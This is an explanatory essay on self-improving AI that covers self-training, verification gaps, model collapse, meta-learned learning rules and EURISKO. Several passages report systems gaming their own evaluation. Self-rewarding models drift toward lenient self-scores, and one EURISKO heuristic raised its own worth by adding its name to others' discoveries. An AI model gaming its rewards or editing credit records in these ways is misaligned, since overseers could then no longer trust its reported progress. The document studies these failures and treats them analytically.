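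Hou and colleagues report that MARS outperforms the Gödel Agent, a program that edits its own code. With voting and advice chosen by category, MARS scored higher on three of the four benchmarks they compared, for example 74.3% against 64.2% in school mathematics. But they took the Gödel Agent's scores from its own paper instead of running both systems side by side. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 with plain self-revision and no advice from MARS scored 36.4%, above the Gödel Agent's 34.9%, so the answering method accounts for some of the differences in score.

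The tests also provide little evidence of transfer. MARS learned from one part of each benchmark and was tested on new questions from the same benchmark, with the same topics and style. The results show that the advice was more than a list of memorised answers, but not that lessons from school mathematics would help with physics, or even with the olympiad problems. Hou and colleagues doubt that their six kinds of error would suit open-ended work, where it is often unclear whether an answer is wrong.

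When Hou and colleagues replaced the analyser with a model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, the results were much the same. Another model could diagnose the agent's errors about as well from the written reasoning and the correct answers. MARS makes only one pass, and its designers fixed the categories of error, the grouping and the way it writes advice. They suggest running it again on the errors that remain, which would give the agent more lessons but not change how it learns from them.

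## Training on one's own judgements: gains and collapse

MARS puts its lessons into the prompt, whereas self-training builds them into the model's weights. The model writes many answers, an evaluator selects some, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The mathematics agent could do this every night with the day's solutions. Whether it improved would depend mostly on how well the evaluator chose.

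### Known answers as the judge

STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves the choice to an answer key. As Liu and van der Schaar describe it, the designers supply a few worked examples with their reasoning and a larger set of problems with only the final answers. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model attempts the problems and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answers match the key.
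3. For problems the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the collected solutions more likely, and the new model starts again at the first step.

Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. But the reasoning a model writes toward a known answer may be unsound, as with the agent that reached 35,280 because a teacher had suggested it.

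Bad reasoning can also pass a check against the answer key when the model has no hint. Chen, Wang and Qu, who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI in July 2026, note that checking only final answers lets in lucky guesses. Suppose the agent understands 40% of a set of questions with four options each and guesses the rest. It will guess another 15% correctly, so 27% of the solutions it trains on (15 of every 55) will contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

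STaR relies on people for correct final answers, which carry information that the model may not have, but nobody has to write out or mark the reasoning. Liu and van der Schaar at one point include STaR among methods that remove the need for correct answers, which is true only of the reasoning.

### The generation-verification gap

If there is no answer key, the model can judge its own solutions. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this could help. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is the increase in accuracy from using the model's own verdicts to filter or reweight its answers.

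Suppose 40% of the mathematics agent's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 64% right, and the gap is 24 percentage points. In general, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the model accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a and b are equal, the result is p, so filtering gains nothing. An agent that accepts 80% of everything will train on 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, which is the same 40% it started with. Being stricter doesn't help unless it changes the ratio of a to b. Accepting 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones also gives 64%, but leaves the agent with only five answers in a hundred to learn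 from.

A second round would raise accuracy to 83% and a third to 93% if the acceptance rates stayed the same, but that is unlikely. Suppose the agent always accepts the same wrong solutions, for instance because it doesn't realise that rotating everyone around a table leaves the seating unchanged. After one round of successful training, it would write only solutions that it accepts, so another round of filtering would remove nothing and 36% of the solutions would still be wrong.

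Song and colleagues found much the same when they repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The two smallest models gained more accuracy than the gap could account for, because training had also taught them to put their answers in the format the test required, which raised their scores without improving their reasoning.

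Song and colleagues also measured the gap for a single round on different kinds of task, sampling 128 answers to each question. The table shows accuracy before filtering (in per cent) and the gap (in percentage points) for three sizes of Qwen-2. For trivia, they tried two ways of filtering, and the table shows the larger gap.

| Model size (weights) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
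|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes about the same knowledge as supplying it, so the models had little to gain from checking. Checking a finished 4 × 4 sudoku is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest model could check well enough to benefit, and its accuracy nearly tripled. The smaller models may have struggled because they had seen plenty of marked mathematics in training but few marked sudokus.

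One of the experiments gives some support to Liu and van der Schaar's worry that an agent's ability to solve problems can outgrow its ability to check its solutions. When the checker stayed the same, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became stronger, presumably because its errors were harder to spot. But a stronger model is usually a better checker too. When models reasoned before scoring their own mathematics, those trained with more computation closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score.

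Combining checks can also help. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, keeping the answers that the model rated most likely to be correct gave a gap of 5.3 points, and keeping those it scored highly after some reasoning gave 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both checks gave 7.7. Each check removed some wrong answers that the other let through.

### Using what a model already recognises

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own answers can make information it already has easier to use, much as a person who can't recall a name may recognise it at once in a list. They accept that this training creates no new information. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about its source.

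A language model can have this difficulty because it writes one piece of text at a time. Suppose it can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6, but none of its continuations has a probability above 0.3, so no complete solution that starts this way has a probability above 0.18. The second opening has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation with a probability of 0.9, so the complete solution has a probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next piece will choose the first opening and miss the most likely solution. Computing the probability of a given solution is easy, but finding the most likely one can be intractable because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with their length.

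Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward the responses it rates most highly. The rating could be a score that the model writes, but their theory uses the simplest choice, the logarithm of the response's probability. One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each question, keep the one with the highest rating, and train on it. Another is to use the rating as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then gives response y a probability proportional to

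π(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π(y) is the original probability, r(y) is the rating and β is the strength of the penalty. When the rating is log π(y), this amounts to raising every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaling so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As β approaches zero, the likeliest response takes all the probability.

Sharpening improves a model's answers only if the responses it rates highly tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Sampling 50 responses and choosing the most probable one often gave better answers than choosing the most likely piece of text at each step. They then trained some of the models on responses chosen this way. The trained models performed significantly better without this sampling, so much of the search no longer had to be repeated for each new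 question.

The method also works only if the original model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If one solution in a thousand is right, 50 samples have only a 5% chance of including a right one. Huang and colleagues prove that no method does better in the worst case than training on the best samples when good responses are common enough. They also show that, in theory, reinforcement learning can overcome a shortage of good responses if it deliberately explores unusual responses.

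### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Rewards based on correct answers bring in outside information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit such training to what the model already knows. Researchers disagree about how much it adds in practice. Chen and colleagues report that whether post-training only amplifies latent ability, rather than creating new ability, has become a research question of its own.

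A common way to study the question is to give a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If training raises pass@1 but the original model does better with a hundred attempts, training seems to have made some solutions more frequent at the expense of others. Song and colleagues found this pattern when models trained on their own judgements: pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the models failed to recognise right answers that they seldom produced. The result may not hold when the rewards come from an answer key instead.

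Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which matter more when k is large. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the original model's success with many attempts may therefore reflect luck rather than ability. A solution may also be too rare to count as an existing ability in practice. If a proof appears once in a million attempts before training and in half of attempts afterwards, most people would say that the model has learned to prove the theorem.

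Reinforcement learning might also reach solutions that the original model would practically never have written. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each one once in a thousand attempts. It would take both about once in a million. If easier problems reward each step separately, both become common, and the model starts to solve the hard problem. This requires suitable easier problems and, as Llama's results in Countdown suggest, a model that already takes the steps at least occasionally. The idea that training concentrates existing ability explains the short self-training experiments well, but it is a weaker guide to long training on varied problems with reliable answers.

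### Loops that reward confident errors

When there is no answer key, developers can have a model attempt each question many times and reward the attempts that agree with the most common answer. This is often sensible because incorrect attempts tend to produce many different answers, while correct ones all produce the same answer. It fails when many attempts share a mistake. For example, if a model is asked how many ways nine people can sit around a circular table with two of them apart, and it counts every rotation as a new seating, it will always get 272,160, which is nine times the correct answer.

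For example, a model might face 60 easier questions and 40 harder ones. On each easier question, its most common answer is the right one. On each harder question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common for that question at the start.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
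|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| At least one right answer in ten attempts, before | Nearly 100% | 97% | 99% |
| At least one right answer in ten attempts, after | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Overall accuracy rises by 15 points, but the model no longer gets any of the harder questions right. More rounds of training can't fix this because the model now gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question. The loss doesn't show in the reward, which reaches its maximum on all 100 questions.

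Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure a self-confirming loop. Any reward that increases with the model's confidence can produce it, and they cite Tan and colleagues' diagnosis that such rewards favour the mistakes the model is most sure of. An agent is at less risk if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though models' confidence often separates them poorly.

Voting doesn't work for essays or dialogue, where no two answers are the same. A self-rewarding language model instead writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself, and training then favours the answers with higher scores. Because the same weights write and score the answers, training could improve the model's scoring along with its writing, but it could also make the scoring more lenient.

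Models often score their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. High scores do no harm if wrong answers still score lower. But suppose 40% of the mathematics agent's answers are right, and it trains only on those it scores 10. If it at first gives a 10 to 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 64% of its training data will be correct. If it later gives a 10 to 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, only 41% will be correct, barely more than with no filtering. Its average score would have gone up, which an engineer might mistake for progress.

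One response is to train the judge as well. In meta-rewarding, the model learns from its better answers, and it also evaluates its own judgements and learns from the better ones. This could correct careless scoring, but it is less likely to correct a misconception that affects the answer, the judgement and the evaluation of the judgement. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential open question for this family of methods is whether a verifier that trains itself escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

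### Model collapse

Self-training can also go wrong without a judge. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues as showing that models lose diversity when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. This loss, which begins with rare cases, is usually called model collapse.

A simple model shows how collapse happens. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, and its successor learns to give each answer exactly as often as it occurs among them. An answer that the first model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in the 100. If it doesn't appear, the successor will never give it, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

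Let D be the chance that two answers drawn at random from the model are different. Two answers from the successor come from the same training example with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise, they come from two separate examples, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity of the successor is therefore

D′ = (1 − 1/N) × D.

With 100 answers per generation, the model loses half its diversity in about 69 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. Answers survive by chance, and the process doesn't favour wrong ones over right ones.

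One remedy is to keep the original data. Suppose the collection starts with 100 answers written by people, every generation adds 100 from the latest model, and each new model trains on the whole collection. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection than the last, so its sampling errors matter less. In the same simple model, diversity falls by less than 1% in total, however many generations follow. The collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described therefore results from replacing old data with new, and developers can accumulate data instead.

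Adding fresh human data has a similar effect. Zenil considers a model that fits its training data perfectly. In every generation, a constant share α of that data comes from people. After t generations, (1 − α)ᵗ of the model's original deviation from the human data remains. If α is 10%, about 12% remains after 20 generations. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so they would keep some error.

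Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. Nobody has established how little outside data is enough. In both of these calculations, the best a model can do is copy human data faithfully, so preventing collapse only preserves what the model has learned, and any improvement has to come from something else.

### Can a closed loop keep improving?

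Zenil's main argument is that a training loop closed to independent evidence has no reliable direction of improvement. A language model is usually trained to match the frequencies in its training data. If the data are a large enough sample of its own outputs, it already matches them perfectly, so training doesn't change it. A limited sample does change it, but at random. To improve, the model needs a criterion that ranks some outputs above others and doesn't merely reflect the probabilities it already assigns.

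An early version of the paper went much further, claiming to prove that a model must degenerate if the share of outside data in its training approaches zero. But the amount of outside data can keep growing even as its share shrinks, and that data may continue to correct the model if the training sets also grow fast enough to keep sampling errors small. The revised version no longer claims that degeneration is inevitable and limits its mathematics to the particular loops it analyses.

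Zenil illustrates the argument with 48 hidden rules, each producing a string of zeros and ones. A program sees the first eight digits, looks for rules that fit them, and adds one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, it adds the digit its current rule predicts, while in the two open loops it receives a true digit.

| Source of the new digits | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
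|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit from a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit from where the candidate rules disagree most | 100% | 100% |

The program remained perfectly consistent with its evidence in all three cases, so its consistency did not reveal that the closed loop was making no progress. The rest of the result was almost inevitable, because the open loops received 14 true digits that the closed loop did not receive and could not have worked out by reasoning.

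The experiment also leaves out hidden knowledge, which is the main reason to expect self-training to help a language model. In another of Zenil's experiments, programs always predicted later digits from the same 16 digits. They predicted better when allowed to search longer rules, and the best method reached 74.8%, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. More computation on the same evidence can therefore bring gains, as Huang and colleagues argue. A closed loop can improve for a while by using what the model already has, and Zenil's argument is best read as denying that this can continue indefinitely.

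AlphaZero, a program that learned board games, trained only on games it played against itself, yet it kept improving well past the point where Song and colleagues' models stopped. Zenil argues that self-play of this kind is not a counterexample, because the loop is not closed. The rules of the game decide who has won, however confident the program is that it is winning.

Mathematics can work in the same way if the model writes its proofs in a formal language. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, will reject an invalid proof however confident the model is. The checker gives the model a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, even though in one sense it adds no information, since all the theorems are consequences of the axioms. The supply of theorems is also endless. Chen and colleagues report that self-play works remarkably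 well where a program can verify the results. In two systems they describe, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a model sets itself problems without any human examples. In R-Zero, one copy of the model tries to find problems at the limit of what another can solve.

The proof checker can run on the agent's own computer, as part of its scaffold, and still be independent, because the model's beliefs can't change its verdict. Independence is a matter of degree. The mathematics agent could test its formula for round tables on four people, two of whom must sit apart, by listing the seatings and finding that there are two. Listing them carefully gives it a partly independent check without outside help. But if it counts rotations as different seatings, its formula and its list will both give eight, and it will take the agreement as confirmation.

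This makes Zenil's thesis more plausible but also harder to test, because whenever a loop keeps improving, a defender can look for an independent check somewhere inside it and say that the loop was open. Zenil does say that a system would count against the thesis if it learned only by matching its own outputs, had no independent evaluation or equivalent, and still made lasting, externally verifiable improvements across changing fields. The work discussed here includes no such system.

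Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests that run a program, models trained to judge, and a model's own confidence. They report that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with more reliable evaluators, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. They also cite the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The amount of new information in the revisions fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. A fall isn't always a bad sign, since a model should leave a good answer alone. The rise after verification is better evidence that the models had been stuck.

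An independent check alone is not enough to prevent collapse. Lin, whom Chen and colleagues cite, trained models to write code, with rewards based on whether the code worked. Accuracy rose and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and standard methods of keeping a model close to its earlier versions did not stop this. In self-play, a model that also writes the problems can settle on a narrow range that earns rewards, leaving it little new to learn. Chen and colleagues call this diversity collapse and distinguish it from model collapse, where the answers lose their variety.

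The last failure in their list, frame lock-in, occurs when a loop keeps training an agent toward a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. This can happen even when the rewards are accurate, the problems are varied and the training is stable. The mathematics agent could keep getting better at seating problems, with a flawless proof checker, long after its users had moved on to algebra. Its results would not reveal the mistake, because the checker evaluates the proofs and not the choice of what to prove. Chen and colleagues add that there is scattered evidence of this failure but that few researchers have studied it.

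They also describe a related problem they call scientific amnesia. A developer may improve a model's behaviour with each training campaign, while the system accumulates no knowledge of how to run the next campaign better.

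## Learning a better way to learn

Meta-learning is one way to avoid scientific amnesia. From many learning episodes, it produces a procedure that learns better in later ones.

Researchers usually set it up as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a learner adapts to one task. The outer loop changes how the learner adapts, based on its results across many tasks. Suppose the mathematics agent spends each week on a new topic. The inner loop is the week's practice, and the outer loop compares the weeks. It might find that the agent learns faster when it starts each topic with small cases. If φ stands for everything the outer loop can change, its aim is to maximise

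average over tasks of score(learn(φ, task)),

where learn(φ, task) is the learner after it has practised the task in the way φ prescribes.

### A network that learns to explore

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. The gambler has to explore both levers long enough to find the better one, and then exploit it. If the levers pay out 30% and 80% of the time, each pull of the worse lever earns half a payout less on average than a pull of the better one.

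In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 20,000 sessions of 100 pulls, with new payout probabilities in each session. The network was recurrent, so its activations at one step fed into the next and could serve as a memory. At each step, it received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new machines.

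The network still learned about each new machine. Its activations carried information about earlier wins and losses, and the frozen weights determined how that information affected the next choice. The outer loop had therefore produced a second learning algorithm, separate from the one that set the weights. This algorithm lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. The result averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would have done worse. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the reward from its input.

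The outer loop can also find strategies that give up immediate reward for information. In one task, the network had eleven levers and five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the informative lever once and the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten levers in random order until one gives 5, then staying with it, would earn only 11 on average. An agent that maximized only its next reward would never pull the informative lever, because that lever gives 0.55 on average and a random choice among the others gives 1.4. The network found the better strategy because training rewarded the total over all five pulls.

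In another task, the payout probabilities drifted quickly in some sessions and slowly in others. The network behaved as if it used a higher learning rate when the probabilities drifted quickly, and it did better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the best fixed learning rate. Koch would still count this as local change if the procedure that adapts the network's choices stays fixed during the session. Only the outer loop changes that procedure, and it had stopped running.

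Duan, Schulman and colleagues used a very similar method in *RL²* (2016), on machines with up to 50 levers. With 5 levers and 100 pulls, their network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 and the Gittins method earned 463.7. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could evidently run a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

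It can be hard to tell what such a network has learned. Wang and colleagues found that their network's choices in a two-stage decision task looked like those of a planner with a model of how its actions lead to outcomes, but they warned that other explanations were possible. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* later analysed a network trained in the same way and found that it more closely resembled a simple Bayesian learner, which updates the probability that one outcome is better than the other.

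### Discovered learning rules

A learning algorithm stored inside a recurrent network is hard to transfer to an agent with different inputs and actions. An alternative is to learn a separate rule that can train many kinds of agent. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) learned such a rule on toy environments, and agents that used it could learn to play Atari games fairly well.

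*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a much larger attempt at Google DeepMind. Each agent outputs action probabilities and a set of other numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and outputs as input and produces targets for those outputs. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

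The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own environment. The outer loop measures the agents' performance, calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected it, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly. Over time, the numbers without an assigned meaning came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

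The researchers learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. They learned a second, Disco103, from those games and two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They tested both rules on games they had not used to learn either one, including Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or outperformed leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks, and that it became stronger as they added more varied environments.

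When discovery ends, the meta-network's weights are fixed, so training more agents with Disco103 would not improve it. People designed the outer loop, chose the environments and made reward the criterion, and none of these changed during discovery.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether randomly generated games could replace the human-designed ones. Random neural networks determined how each game responded to actions and most of what it rewarded. GREMLIN learned its rule from 16 such games with less than a hundredth of the experience that Disco57 needed. Gaspard then used this rule to train new agents on six human-designed games and compared it with Disco103 and with DQN, a well-known hand-designed method. The table shows average scores over five agents, where higher is better.

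| Game | GREMLIN before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's training improved its average score on every game, so training on random games can improve a learning rule. But scores varied widely between agents. In Space Invaders, three of its agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule. Gaspard also carried out only one discovery run, which isn't enough to tell how often the method works.

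DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, but this comparison does not directly test DeepMind's claims. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers, whereas DeepMind's Atari agents were large networks that learned from images. The agents trained with the learned rules also chose their actions partly at random during the test, while DQN always took the action it rated highest.

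### When the tasks change

A learned rule is efficient partly because it relies on regularities in the tasks it was learned from. Wang and colleagues showed this by training networks on two-lever machines whose payout probabilities always added up to 100%, so pulling either lever gave information about both. These networks did better on such machines than networks trained on machines with independent levers, but worse when the levers were independent.

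Suppose two independent levers pay out 60% and 90% of the time. If the probabilities had to add up to 100%, the 60% lever would be the better one. A network that relied on that rule could settle on that lever and average 0.3 fewer payouts per pull than it would with the other. More pulls would only confirm the 60% figure, so the network would have no reason to try the other lever again.

The difficulty of the training tasks matters too. Networks trained on linked machines with payout probabilities of 25% and 75% did well on harder ones with 40% and 60%, but those trained on the harder machines transferred poorly to the easier ones.

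GREMLIN may have had too narrow a range of tasks. Its games lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach the goal, and it gets no credit until it does. GREMLIN's agents learned Acrobot slowly. But Gaspard also gave GREMLIN little training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

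Each of DiscoRL's environments contained only one learning agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on agents whose partners were also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start, a small decline that the team's rising score had hidden.

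Disco103 did better in other conditions. After eight times as much navigation training, its agents overtook those trained by MAPPO, a hand-designed method, including with unfamiliar partners. In a cooking game, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO's agents scored only 2.99, down from 18.49 with the partners they had trained with. Luo and Li present their findings as laws, a strong word for results from a few simulated tasks, but the findings do show that a rule's ranking can change with the length of training and the choice of partner.

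Restricting the search can make learned rules more dependable. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) considers only rules of a form that, in theory, guarantees steady improvement. The outer loop can then adapt the rule to its training tasks without losing the guarantee, but it can't discover a good rule of any other form. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews other approaches, including building symmetries into the rule and generating environments to expose its weaknesses.

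### Can the outer loop improve itself?

People designed the outer loop in each of these systems, and Duan and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can limit what the inner learner achieves. Improving the outer loop by hand is also difficult. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the available methods had been compared very little.

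A third loop could improve the second, but the computation required would grow quickly. If learning one task takes 100 steps and the outer loop needs 100 such tasks, a third loop that runs the outer loop 100 times takes a million steps. The third loop may also be unstable. DiscoRL's outer loop relies on estimates of how a change to the rule affects later learning. If the effect grows by 10% at each step, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and if it shrinks by 10% at each step, almost nothing is left. Either way, the estimate is a poor guide to how the rule should change, and a third loop would have to trace effects through far more steps.

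In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed putting all the levels into one network. His self-referential network could read and change its own weights while it ran, including the weights that determined how it made such changes. Gradient descent would choose the starting weights based on how well the network performed afterwards. The proposal was mainly theoretical and left open whether such training would be stable in practice.

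Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022. At each step, the network's weight matrix W produces an output and also an instruction for changing itself:

W′ = W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ,

where k is a pattern that W has chosen, v̄ is W's current response to it, v is the response W has chosen as a target, and β is the size of the correction. The Rescorla–Wagner equation likewise corrects an expectation by a fraction of its error. Here, however, the network sets the target and the fraction, and each correction can alter how it sets them next time. Gradient descent again selected the starting weights, using a measure of success that the researchers had chosen. Training was stable enough for the network to compete with similar ones at learning new image categories from a few examples and at playing several games. The researchers fixed the form of the equation, so the network could not replace it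 with a different kind of update.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) removed gradient descent from the outer loop. They ran many versions of a self-modifying network and gave more computing time to those that received more reward. A network that damaged itself would lose computing time to better ones, which offers some protection against instability. The method worked on bandit problems and simple control tasks, but it is unclear whether it would work on much harder ones.

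Metz and colleagues applied a similar idea to learned optimisers in 2021. A learned optimiser is a neural network that does the job normally done by a fixed formula. These networks had usually been trained with a hand-designed optimiser, but Metz and colleagues started with a population of random learned optimisers, used them to train themselves, and favoured those that did best. Progress was slow at first and then sped up, because better optimisers were also better at training themselves. This is a real feedback loop, but optimisers that start out random have a lot of room to improve, so the early acceleration doesn't show how far the process could go.

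Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that simple evolution can improve every level at once. A population reproduces with random changes, and the best performers survive. They proved for a simple case that this selects for better ways of changing, better ways of changing those, and so on, without a separate loop for each level. Evolution also avoids tracing effects back through long chains of learning, a common source of instability. Lu and colleagues found that the higher levels helped in forecasting tasks.

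### Why another level still needs a selection rule

Koch argues that a system choosing between modifications needs a standard that stays stable during the choice, even if the system revises it later. Suppose the mathematics agent has one procedure for solving problems, another for improving the first, and a third for improving the second. If it randomly alters the third and cannot judge the result, it is as likely to keep a harmful change as a useful one. Adding a fourth procedure to improve the third would leave the same problem. Self-referential networks have no separate top level, but they still need a way to favour good self-changes over bad ones. The systems above used performance on tasks that people had chosen.

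The same standard can apply to every level, as in Lu and colleagues' method. Suppose two versions of the agent both score 50, but one gains a point per round and the other gains three. After ten rounds, they score 60 and 80. Keeping the higher scorer therefore also keeps the better learner, without a separate measurement of how fast each one learns.

The result depends on when the selection happens. If the slower learner starts at 60 and the faster one still starts at 50, the faster one is behind until the fifth round, and any earlier selection would discard it. In Gaspard's results on Acrobot, GREMLIN's agents averaged −499 after 500,000 steps, which is close to total failure, but after four million steps, four of the five had learned to reach the goal. An outer loop that compared rules on Acrobot after 500,000 steps would have had almost no evidence in GREMLIN's favor.

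Chance can also distort the selection. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of hand-designed reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. In one robot task, the same version scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A single run could have made it look excellent or worthless. Testing 230 versions thoroughly would have taken about 1,330 hours of processor time, so RLDiscover gives most versions one short run, tests the promising ones for longer, and reserves three full runs for the five finalists.

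The winners scored higher than the original algorithms on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median improvement for SAC, one of the three algorithms, was 39.8% when the search began from the researchers' own version. On nine tasks where the search began from stronger public versions, the median was 2.6%. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from improving a weak starting point.

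Even these figures may be somewhat too high, since the three runs used to choose the winner also appear to supply its reported score. Suppose five finalists are equally good, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 100 points between runs. The best of their three-run averages would typically exceed their true level by about 67 points through luck. Testing the winner again with new random starting conditions would remove this advantage.

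## Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

A learning procedure stored in a network's weights is hard to read. A program can instead store its improvement procedure as text or code and edit it like any other file. The mathematics agent could rewrite the procedure that revises its prompt, though it would still need an evaluator to judge the new version.

### EURISKO

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, rules of thumb such as examining the extreme cases of an interesting concept. AM started from sets and reached numbers and then primes, but after that it found less and less. Lenat concluded that it had outgrown its heuristics, which it could not change.

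AM's successor, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could alter another heuristic or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that affected how often the program used it. This worth rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Lenat entered its fleet in a national tournament in 1981 and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again the next year with a new design. But Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's results and steered it away from unpromising ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

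One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that after other heuristics made valuable discoveries, it added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO was meant to reward useful discoveries, but it measured them by recorded credit, which any heuristic could edit. The heuristics could have edited an ordinary safeguard too, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

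In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's success to the programming language Lisp. Many basic mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small random change to one definition often produces another meaningful one. For example, AM had a short program that tested whether two lists were equal by comparing them item by item. Deleting the item comparison left a program that tested whether the lists were the same length, which led AM to the idea of number.

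As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, and random changes mostly produced nonsense. Suppose one change in five to a short definition is useful, but only one in 10,000 to a long one. A program that tries 1,000 changes to the short definition will find about 200 useful ones. If it tries 1,000 changes to the long definition, it has about a 90% chance of finding none.

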